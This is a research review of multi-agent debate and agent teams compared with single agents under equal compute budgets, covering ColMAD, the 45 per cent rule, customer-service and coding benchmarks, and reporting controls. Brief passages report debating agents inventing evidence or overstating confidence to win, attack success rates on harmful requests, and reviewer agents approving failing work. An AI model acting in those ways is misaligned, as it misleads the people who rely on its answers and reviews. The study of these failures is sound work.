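Debate prompts usually tell agents either to defend opposite answers or to work towards agreement. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that both goals can hinder the search for truth. Agents told to defend an answer may invent evidence or exaggerate their confidence to win, while agents told to reach agreement may drop correct objections.

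They model this as a game in which two debaters send messages to a judge, who must decide between two answers. In competitive debate, one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games can have a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages don't depend on which answer is right and the judge learns nothing from them. Neither debater can do better by changing its messages, because the judge ignores them. In the worst case, the judge is only as accurate as it would be without the debate.

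In consensus-seeking debate, the judge sees only the points on which the agents agree. Discarding the disagreements can't add information, so the best possible judge does at least as well with the full transcript. In the third design, collaborative debate, each debater's reward depends on how much its message reduces uncertainty about the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that the judge's error is lowest in collaborative debate, followed by consensus-seeking and then competitive debate.

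The definitions produce part of this ranking. The theorem considers the worst equilibrium for the judge in competitive debate, but the best one in the other two designs. The theory also assumes that collaborative debaters want to be informative, whereas in practice a prompt has to make them want this. More information does not always reduce errors, although one of the propositions implies that it does. If a judge is 80 per cent sure that an answer is wrong and a message changes that to either 90 or 70 per cent, the verdict stays the same. The theory explains how the older designs can fail, but experiments are needed to show whether the new one works.

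Chen and colleagues call their practical version ColMAD. Two different models first judge independently whether a response contains an error. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict but is also prompted to look for evidence the other missed, accept valid points and name a possible flaw in its own argument. A program checks that quotations match the source word for word. A judge, which is the same model as one of the debaters, then reads the transcript and decides.

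The main test used 420 responses by GPT-4, which had to write maths problems to a specification, check claims against evidence, or decide whether questions were answerable. The score, F2, combines *precision*, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with *recall*, the share of the errors that get flagged:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows average F2 over ten runs. F2 gives recall more weight than precision, because a missed error can do more harm than a false alarm. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

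| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did very badly. ColMAD beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points, which is modest compared with the lead of up to 10 points over earlier protocols reported in the conference abstract of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*. ColMAD also beat the better single model for three of the four pairs. In single runs, which also included two pairs with DeepSeek-R1, it had the highest average F2 of any debate method on all six pairs.

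### Is the judge just finding more errors?

F2 is a poor measure for this test because about 62 per cent of the GPT-4 responses contain errors. A program that flagged every response would have a recall of 100 per cent and an average F2 of about 89.2. ColMAD's best average is lower, at 86.3 in a single run, and the published scores for human annotators give almost the same average as the program, 89.4. Average F1, which weights precision and recall equally, better separates the human annotators from the program. The humans score 92.0 and the program scores 76.8. ColMAD scores between 73.9 and 78.0, and beats the program with only one of the six pairs.

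The published scores also show how many responses ColMAD flagged. In the single run with its best pair, it flagged 135 of the 140 maths responses, although only 87 had errors. On answerability, GPT-4o-mini alone flagged 107 responses and was right about 68 of them, while ColMAD flagged 120 and was right about 78. ColMAD found ten more errors but also raised three more false alarms. Flagging another 13 responses at random would have found seven or eight errors. The difference is some sign of better judgement, but most of the gain in recall could come from flagging more responses.

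This problem also affects the equal-budget comparison, which is otherwise a good one. Chen and colleagues gave self-consistency the same number of tokens as ColMAD, about 14,700 per response, and ColMAD scored higher. They also ran a roster vote by sampling both models repeatedly. Its average F2 levelled off at about 82 by 28 calls, below ColMAD. The exact size of ColMAD's lead is uncertain, since its best pair scored 86.3 in the single run but averaged 83.5 over ten runs at a higher temperature. The comparison also didn't adjust the voting threshold. With F2 as the goal, a vote could flag a response when only a third of the samples find an error, instead of requiring a majority.

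ColMAD seems to need two different models. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 80.9, while a single agent averaged 82.2. The quotation checks, confidence estimates and self-criticism in its prompts add little to F2, which fell only from 86.2 to 85.6 when Chen and colleagues removed them. Consensus-seeking debate had scored 85.5 with the same pair of models in the main results. The instruction to collaborate may matter mostly because it avoids the harm that competition causes.

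### Difficult maths and harmful requests

If agents can recognise a correct minority answer, this should help most on hard problems, where right answers are rare. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* tested this by giving self-consistency and debate up to 16 responses per problem. The easier set was MATH500, and the harder set was 60 problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

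On MATH500, the vote matched or beat debate for nearly every model. The results on AIME depended on the model, as the table shows. Each debate score is the best of three arrangements, with two, four or eight agents.

| Model | Vote, AIME | Best debate, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7 | 13.3 |
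| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 13.3 |

The paper concludes that debate helps more with weaker models and harder problems. The pattern is suggestive, but the differences are small. Debate leads by between one and two problems out of 60 with the two smallest models and trails by two with GPT-4o. Debate doubled the smallest model's accuracy, but only from about 1.3 problems solved to about 2.7, averaged over three runs.

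Tracking individual answers gives a better argument for debate. When only one of four copies of Qwen2.5-3B started with the right answer to a MATH500 question, debate ended with the right answer 64 per cent of the time. A vote at the start would usually have missed the right answer. But fresh samples would also have corrected some of these votes, and drawing 12 more samples for the same questions would show how much of the 64 per cent depends on the other copies reading the correct solution.

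Mixing models didn't help on MATH500. Teams that combined Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2-9B scored between their best and worst members, usually below Qwen alone. The weaker models could rarely solve a problem that Qwen couldn't.

The results for safety were different. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* also gave agents harmful requests and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of requests that led to a harmful response. Debate among copies of one model had a higher rate than a single direct answer, but a lower rate than repeated self-revision. When the team mixed models, further passes gradually lowered the rate. The paper suggests that copies tend to adopt one another's helpful but unsafe answers, whereas in mixed teams one model's refusal can lead the others to refuse.

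Chen and colleagues didn't find the same benefit when they paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on harmful requests. With eight calls, repeated sampling gave an attack success rate of 31.7 per cent for Qwen alone and 15.3 per cent for Llama alone. When the two models debated to reach consensus, the rate rose from 20.3 per cent with two calls to 23.2 per cent with eight. ColMAD, which uses different debate rules, kept it between 0 and 0.3 per cent, so the rules mattered more than the mix of models.

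ColMAD's largest gain by far is in safety, but that result needs a control like the one for error detection, because a system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. The result would show better judgement only if the same debate setup also answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Choosing which questions to debate

Debate might help on selected questions even if it does no better than voting on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared three methods on 300 MuSiQue questions: one greedy response, a vote over three samples, and a debate in which two agents wrote three responses each and a moderator gave the verdict. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens.

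With Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods scored 39.7, 40.3 and 43.7 per cent. A perfect selector, which picked a method with the right answer whenever there was one, would have scored 57.7 per cent. With Ministral 3 8B, the best single method scored 49.0 per cent, and a perfect selector would have scored 62.7 per cent.

These gaps of about 14 points overstate what choosing the right method could achieve. Three attempts with the same method would also succeed on different questions, partly by luck. If three independent attempts were each right 40 per cent of the time, at least one would be right 78 per cent of the time, even if choosing between methods in advance gained nothing. A fair estimate would subtract the gap found by running one method three times.

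Hu and colleagues then looked for a signal that a program could check before starting a debate. Disagreement among the three samples was the most useful signal. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Answers from three samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
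| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped only when all three answers differed. Debating only those questions gave 45.0 per cent accuracy, 1.3 points higher than debating every question. For Ministral, the same rule gained 1.7 points over voting on every question. Neither gain was statistically significant, even with both models' results combined.

The paper's title refers to the last two columns. When all three samples give different answers, debate is unlikely to spoil a correct vote, but debate also corrected many votes where samples agreed. The text gives 66 per cent as the share of corrections that followed a unanimous wrong vote, but the table shows 17 of 47 (36 per cent) for Llama. The 66 per cent fits the 31 corrections in which at least two samples agreed. Debating only when all three samples disagree would therefore miss about two-thirds of the questions that debate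 would correct.

The comparison is also unfair to voting on the questions where debate did best. When all three samples differ, there is no majority, so the "vote" is just one response picked by the tie-breaking rule. Debate used seven calls and, on MuSiQue, generated a median of 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while the vote generated 26 to 117. As with Exchange-of-Thought, the missing baseline is voting with more samples after a split, which would break many ties and use no more compute than debate. Until someone compares the two, complete disagreement is a good reason to use more compute, but not necessarily to use it on debate.

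### Conditions that recur and conflict

Many of debate's wins come from questions on which agents disagree. ColMAD debates only those questions, Llama's gain on MuSiQue came from three-way splits, and Heter-MAD gained mainly on questions that one model could solve and the other couldn't. This makes sense, because agents that already agree have little to correct in each other's answers. But additional votes also have the most room to change the result when agents disagree, so these gains don't by themselves show that debate is better than voting.

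Mixture-of-agents and ColMAD both end with a model call that reads the arguments instead of counting answers, and both beat votes whose accuracy had levelled off. A single merging call is therefore the most useful baseline for new debate methods, even when answers can be counted, because it includes the reading step without the repeated exchange.

The evidence on model strength conflicts. On AIME, debate was ahead only with the smaller models. In Ferreira and colleagues' three-model teams, it was ahead only when the models were strong, and weak models clearly worsened the performance of a mixture-of-agents. How hard the problems are for the model may matter more than how strong it is. For debate to help, the model must be able to recognise a good solution, but the problems must be hard enough that it doesn't usually find one. None of these experiments varied model strength and problem difficulty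 separately.

Combining different models gives equally mixed results. ColMAD did worse than a single agent when all its agents used the same model, but mixture-of-agents did well with copies of one model, and teams of different models usually did worse than a vote among the same models. A second model is most likely to help when it is about as good as the first and makes different mistakes. Developers can check this before building a debate by sampling both models on a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often only one of them is right.

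## Do tool-using teams and large agent societies beat one agent on the same budget?

In most tests so far, tool-using teams and large agent societies have not beaten one agent on the same budget. Teams have beaten one agent by wide margins on work that splits into independent parts, such as researching a company from several kinds of source, but those teams usually had two or three times as much compute. Teams have mostly done worse than one agent, even with more compute, when each step depends on the last or when a customer supplies information bit by bit.

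An agent with tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, often for dozens of steps. The outcome may be a repaired program or a changed flight booking, so there is often no short answer to vote on. A fair baseline has to use the budget in another way, such as by allowing more steps, thinking longer at each step, or making several fresh attempts and picking the best with a test suite. Fresh attempts aren't always possible, because an agent that has already refunded a customer can't start again.

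The case for teams is also stronger on tasks that use tools than on short questions. Several agents can search different sources at once, and each has its own context window, so one agent's search results don't crowd out another's or degrade its reasoning. But each agent learns only the part of the others' findings that they pass on.

Errors also carry forward. If a task takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. A reviewer that caught and fixed half of the errors would raise this to 60 per cent. This strongly supports reviewing, but a single agent can also review its own steps.

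### Five designs on six benchmarks

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. They tested a single agent and four team designs with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In the independent design, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work. In the decentralised design, three agents debate. The hybrid design is the centralised one, but the agents can also message each other.

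The table shows average success rates in per cent. Figures marked "about" come from rounded relative changes.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
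| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The study's headline results, which range from +80.8 to −70.0 per cent, are relative changes. In absolute terms, the centralised team gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent and the independent team lost 40 on PlanCraft. The average relative change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3 per cent.

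Transcripts suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the grid and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On a finance question about a merger, a single agent worked through its sources in turn and covered each thinly. The team sent separate agents to read news, company filings and evidence on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

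### Was the compute equal?

Kim and colleagues state that they matched all designs on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and on the maximum number of iterations. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The settings allow one agent 10 iterations, but three debating agents can use 27, because each gets three iterations in each of three passes. The centralised team can use 45, not counting the orchestrator's. In practice, one agent averaged 7.2 turns, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3.

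The paper's efficiency figures also imply unequal token use. The single agent scored 67.7 on a measure of success per 1,000 tokens and the centralised team scored 21.5, although their success rates were almost the same (46.6 and 46.3 per cent). The centralised team must therefore have used about 3.1 times as many tokens as the single agent. The same calculation gives 2.9 times for the decentralised team and 4.8 times for the hybrid. Perhaps the researchers matched only reasoning tokens, while the efficiency measure counts all tokens. Yang and Shi examined the protocol closely and found no description of a token limit enforced during each attempt.

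This casts more doubt on the team's wins than on its losses. If a team fails at PlanCraft even with several times as many turns, giving the single agent more compute would only strengthen the result. The 28-point gain in finance is less certain because the single agent had to stop after ten iterations. It might have closed much of the gap with a limit of 30 and an instruction to cover news, filings and operations separately, but the study did not test this. The study also lacks a majority-vote baseline, and its independent design is not a good substitute because it joins three outputs without choosing between them.

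### How firm is the 45 per cent rule?

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The figure comes from a regression that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates among combinations left out of the fit. A model with four parameters instead of 20 reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add very little to what ability, tools and team size already predict.

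The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered four benchmarks and reported a better fit (R² = 0.513). Adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also weakened its finding that coordination overhead does more harm when there are more tools. The coefficient for that effect is −0.162 on the original four benchmarks (p < 0.001) and −0.033 on all six (p = 0.21).

The threshold is the point where the estimated effect of adding agents reaches zero. With the single agent's success rate measured in standard deviations from its mean, that effect is proportional to

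0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate)

which is zero at 0.17, or roughly 45 per cent according to the paper. But the 0.040 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the mean to 0.7 above it.

The 0.236 is uncertain too. The 260 combinations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value for that coefficient rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They cite the single agent's own success rate as confirmation because that term stays significant. But its coefficient is positive, which shows only that tasks on which one agent does well are easier for every system, not that teams help less on them.

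The rule's most impressive test used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would win in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, the researchers compared the single agent with the best of the four team designs, as the paper's main charts do. Someone choosing a design in advance can't count on picking the best one. Each success rate also came from only 20 tasks, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. If the four designs were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of their four scores would be 11 or 12 points above their true level on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because all four designs attempted the same tasks.

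If we average the four team designs instead of taking the best one, the 45 per cent threshold predicts the result correctly in 13 of the 16 cases. The team still lost in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45 per cent or more, so the warning about strong single agents holds up well. Below 45 per cent, the average team gained in six of nine cases. Across those nine, the single agent averaged 22.8 per cent, each of the three designs with communication averaged 28.3, and the independent design averaged 33.9. The independent team's lead over the other teams is only ten tasks out of 180, but these results give no sign that communication produced the gain.

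A negative link between the single agent's score and the team's gain can also arise by chance. If the single agent happens to do well on a small set of tasks, its score goes up and the team's gain over it goes down. Yang and Shi calculate the size of this effect when true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, each measured rate has an error of 11 points, and the team's true gain is the same everywhere. Under these assumptions, a single agent that scores 10 points higher appears to gain about 2.3 points less from a team.

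Tests of the rule on three newer models, all on BrowseComp-Plus, gave mixed results. The best team for each model scored 48 to 50 per cent, compared with 45 for GPT-5.2 alone, 36 for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2, the strongest single agent, gained the least, as the rule predicts. But the regression predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and it wasn't best for any of them. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version Kim and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

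### Customer service under a token ceiling

Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. One model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and the score depends mainly on whether the database or the customer's device ends up in the right state. Their multi-agent team used three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that had sole access to the tools, and a policy adviser.

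They also enforced the budget. For each combination of model and domain, they ran one agent without a limit and calculated the 75th percentile of tokens generated per conversation. The team could use up to four times that number per conversation, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. A program reserved tokens before every call, warned the agents when few were left and ended the conversation when they ran out. The limit was generous, since no single-agent conversation in those calibration runs had used that many tokens.

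The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks and tied in the other. On average, it scored 30.5 points lower. About a third of its conversations ran out of tokens, and these accounted for roughly three-quarters of the gap.

Yang and Shi looked more closely at the three combinations in which one agent succeeded less than 45 per cent of the time. They ran the team without the ceiling, and they ran one agent through the same cycle of planning and review in a single context, with the ceiling in place. The table shows success rates in per cent.

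| Domain and model | One agent | Team with ceiling | Team without ceiling | One agent that plans and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 36.0 |
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 19.3 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 45.3 |

Without a budget cap, the team in the first row did as well as one agent but generated 5.5 times as many tokens in a typical conversation. The last column suggests that planning and reviewing did little harm on their own. The telecom losses came either from dividing the work among agents or from a fault in how this team divided it.

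The orchestrator wasn't given the tools' descriptions, a design fault that led it to order actions that didn't exist or name their inputs wrongly. Of its orders to change data, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written. Giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix, so a better-built team might have lost by less.

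The results are therefore stronger evidence against this team than against the 45 per cent rule. The rule predicts gains in both telecom rows, but the team lost by 22 and 13 points. However, Yang and Shi tested one team design, whereas Kim and colleagues had picked the best of four. Yang and Shi also couldn't determine whether the team's losses grew with the single agent's ability. The choice of simulated customer may also matter. When a different model played the customer, the team with GPT-5 nano beat one agent on airline tasks by 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 19.

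The team was meant mainly to prevent wrong changes to the database, but there is little evidence that it did. One agent made wrong changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the team in 43, a difference that chance could explain. Failures in which the system never made a required change rose from 126 with one agent to 268 with the team.

### Six published teams with the same tools

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six published team designs in a shared test system called BenchAgent, with the same model, tools and scoring program as a single agent. They ran each system three times with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks, which had 3,302 questions covering reasoning, programming and following instructions. They also ran each system once, with two different models, on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Accuracy is in per cent, and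 the token count is the total read and written per question on the ten benchmarks.

| System | Ten benchmarks | Total tokens | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7 | 23,700 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 30,000 | 36.4 | 24.2 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 103,000 | 38.2 | 19.4 |
| Debate | 74.7 | 33,000 | 37.0 | 17.6 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 8,700 | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 7,700 | 39.4 | 25.5 |
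| AutoGen | 67.9 | 11,600 | 35.8 | 18.8 |

One of the six teams beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, three did on GAIA with GPT-4.1, and none did with Qwen3-32B. The systems had the same step limits but no common token budget. Debate and ChatEval lost on the ten benchmarks despite using more tokens than the single agent, which is clear evidence against them. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their losses don't show how they would do with an equal budget.

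EvoAgent's gain is real, but most of it comes from one benchmark. EvoAgent answered about 101 more questions correctly per run than the single agent, and 65 of those were on BBH. It used a third fewer tokens than the single agent on BBH, so extra compute can't explain the gain there. Better prompts might explain it, because EvoAgent evolves its agents' prompts while the single agent's prompts stayed fixed.

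Dylan and colleagues evolved prompts for a single agent and for a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, giving each the same number of model calls for improving its prompts. They used a small model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Evolving the single agent's prompt raised its success rate from 65.7 to 75.4 per cent. The team reached 76.9 per cent, or two more tasks out of 134, but made 1.8 times as many calls per task. Prompt evolution left the planner and critic with empty prompts, and the critic's interventions never changed the executor's choice. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the team scored 18.5 and the single agent 24.5.

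*TeamBench* (2026) also found problems with reviewing agents. It tested teams built from 13 models, using file permissions to keep each agent to its own role. The teams rarely beat one agent on average, and the reviewers approved many submissions that failed. When prompts alone assigned the roles, pass rates hardly changed, but the reviewers tried to edit the code 3.6 times as often.

Jarvis has the best result for a team in the BenchAgent study. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, it solved 77 of the 165 tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. With this few tasks and only one run, the difference of 9 percentage points could be chance. With Qwen3-32B, Jarvis was 5 points behind. The single agent could also pass web research to a search helper, so it was not strictly a single agent.

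The software around the model may matter more than the number of agents. When Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it solved 110 GAIA tasks with about 53,000 tokens each, compared with 460,000 for BenchAgent's single agent. But Claude Code also created extra agents as it worked, and its other settings were different too, so we can't tell from this result what the extra agents contributed.

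*ST-Bench* (2026) reports a counterexample from scientific data analysis. Nine of ten teams beat a single GPT-5 agent, which scored 11 out of 100, and the best team scored 32. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks. When the best teams produced usable numbers, they met about the same share of the scientific targets as the single agent. The teams' workflows had also been trained on similar tasks. An obvious control would be to automatically restart the single agent, with the error message, whenever it stops without a result.

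### Building whole web applications

Most of these studies used models well behind the best available by late 2026. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) used more recent ones, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model ran both alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could delegate parts of the work to up to five subagents at once. The score is the percentage of an application's tests that pass.

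| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent. Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. However, each setup ran only once.

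Even that gain may be no larger than one agent would achieve with the same extra spending. Increasing Sol's effort from medium to maximum raised the single agent's score from 77.6 per cent at $1.22 to 89.0 per cent at $4.82. A straight line between those two points gives 83.5 per cent at the team's cost of $3.07. If the score rises with the logarithm of cost, the estimate is 85.3 per cent. The team scored 84.9 per cent, between the two estimates. Running the single agent at an intermediate effort would settle the question.

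Most of the extra cost came from agents re-reading text. Each subagent keeps its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work, and the program resends both with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, while the single agent read 55 million. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks, and attributes this to duplicated context, messages between agents and summaries at each handover.

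A lead agent that divides the work and assembles the results may avoid some of the problems that agents have when they work as equals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Diyi Yang, the research's senior author, attributes the loss to poor coordination rather than a lack of programming skill.

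### Do larger societies follow a scaling law?

Some researchers expect much larger groups to show benefits that small teams don't. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) connected agents in networks in which each one refines the work it receives and passes it on. Their system could run more than a thousand agents. They report that performance follows a logistic curve as agents are added: it rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They call this a collaborative scaling law, by analogy with the laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

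But each added agent makes more model calls, so a curve against the number of agents is also a curve against compute. Accuracy under self-consistency, which involves no collaboration, also rises and then levels off as samples are added. To attribute the curve's shape to collaboration, researchers would need to plot a second curve for the same number of calls without a network, using, for example, one agent that keeps revising its own draft or independent drafts that a final call merges. The gap between the curves would show what collaboration adds at each network size.

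Kim and colleagues' smaller experiments give little reason to expect steady gains from adding agents. In teams of one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and then got worse, and decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. The number of turns also grows faster than the team. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as one agent takes, although that extrapolates from averages for much smaller teams.

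Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) shows how hard it is to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra compute. On an internal test of research questions, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a single Opus 4 agent. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

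This is a sensible reason to build a team, since one agent may run out of context before it can use that many tokens. But it is also a reason to doubt that the 90.2 per cent measures the value of the architecture. An equal-budget test would let one agent research the subtopics in turn, saving notes on each and clearing its context before the next.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. In one of its tests, 45 agents shared a forum. A LessWrong summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that the agents were good at starting subagents but didn't treat other agents as peers with goals of their own. Highly parallel tasks were far easier for multi-agent systems. This fits the contrasts between finance and PlanCraft, and between Vals AI's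 lead agents and Stanford's pairs.

### Dozens of agents and one large proof

The most impressive results for large teams come from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). The following month, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff finished it in 24 days.

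These projects suit a team unusually well. A long proof breaks down into intermediate results, each with an exact statement, so one agent can use a result that another is still proving. A program checks every step, so a wrong argument can't spread unnoticed. The program does the reviewing, which agents did badly in TeamBench and hardly at all in Dylan and colleagues' experiment.

The proofs show that large teams can complete work on this scale, but only a run by one agent with the same total compute could show that a team was necessary. If 40 agents had worked continuously for 11 days, one agent at the same speed would need 440 days. A more practical experiment would give one agent and a team the same chapter of the proof, with the same plan, tools and token budget, and compare how many results each proves.

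Future teams may also work together better. The research institute Epoch AI argued in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that most multi-agent setups relied on elaborate prompts and that this was unlikely to last. Most of the controlled studies described here used prompts to assign roles within teams. A model trained to delegate could do better than those teams, though the same training might also help it organise its own work.

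### Speed

A team can be worth its cost without being more accurate than one agent, because its agents work in parallel and may finish sooner. A separate test of speed compares the elapsed time and cost of the team and the single agent at the same quality of result. It includes a single agent run at lower effort, since that can also save time.

Vals AI also recorded times. At maximum effort, Sol's team took a median of 27.6 minutes and one agent took 38.4, with similar scores. The team therefore saved about 11 minutes but cost 1.8 times as much. At medium effort it saved only half a minute. Opus's teams were slower than one agent, taking 26.6 minutes instead of 20.3 at medium effort and 174 instead of 75 at maximum. Opus's lead agent usually planned how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, so much of the work still happened in sequence.

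A simple formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much sequential work limits a team. If a share s of the job has to happen in order and n agents divide the rest evenly, the job takes

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one agent would need. With five agents and half of the work in sequence, that is 60 per cent, and no number of agents can bring it below 50. Sol's team at maximum effort took 72 per cent of the single agent's time. With five subagents and no extra work, that would correspond to about 65 per cent of the job being sequential. The true share is probably lower, because coordinating the team adds work of its own.

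Switching models can save more time than adding agents. One Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5 per cent in 20.3 minutes for $4.08. The Sol team at maximum effort scored 90.4 per cent, took seven minutes longer and cost more than twice as much.

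## What should a paper report before its gain is believed?

A paper that reports a multi-agent gain should show how much of the gain remains when simpler methods get the same models, tools and compute, and how much of the remainder could be due to chance. The table lists seven controls and the rival explanation each one tests.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| One response with the best single prompt | The system's prompts explain the task better |
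| A majority vote over as many responses as the system writes | The system gets more attempts |
| A majority vote that uses as many total tokens | The system processes more text |
| One agent with the system's whole thinking budget | The system reasons for longer |
| A roster vote | One model is stronger, or knows things the others don't |
| The same team, revising without any exchange | Role prompts and second drafts raise accuracy |
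| The same team, exchanging irrelevant text | Any change to the prompt shifts the answers |

Running them in this order makes sense because the first few take little compute and are often enough to decide whether to believe the gain. A paper that only recommends a system can stop at the roster vote, but one that attributes its gain to interaction between agents needs all seven.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran several of these controls on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The debate had five agents and three passes.

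| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 40.8 | 1,172 |
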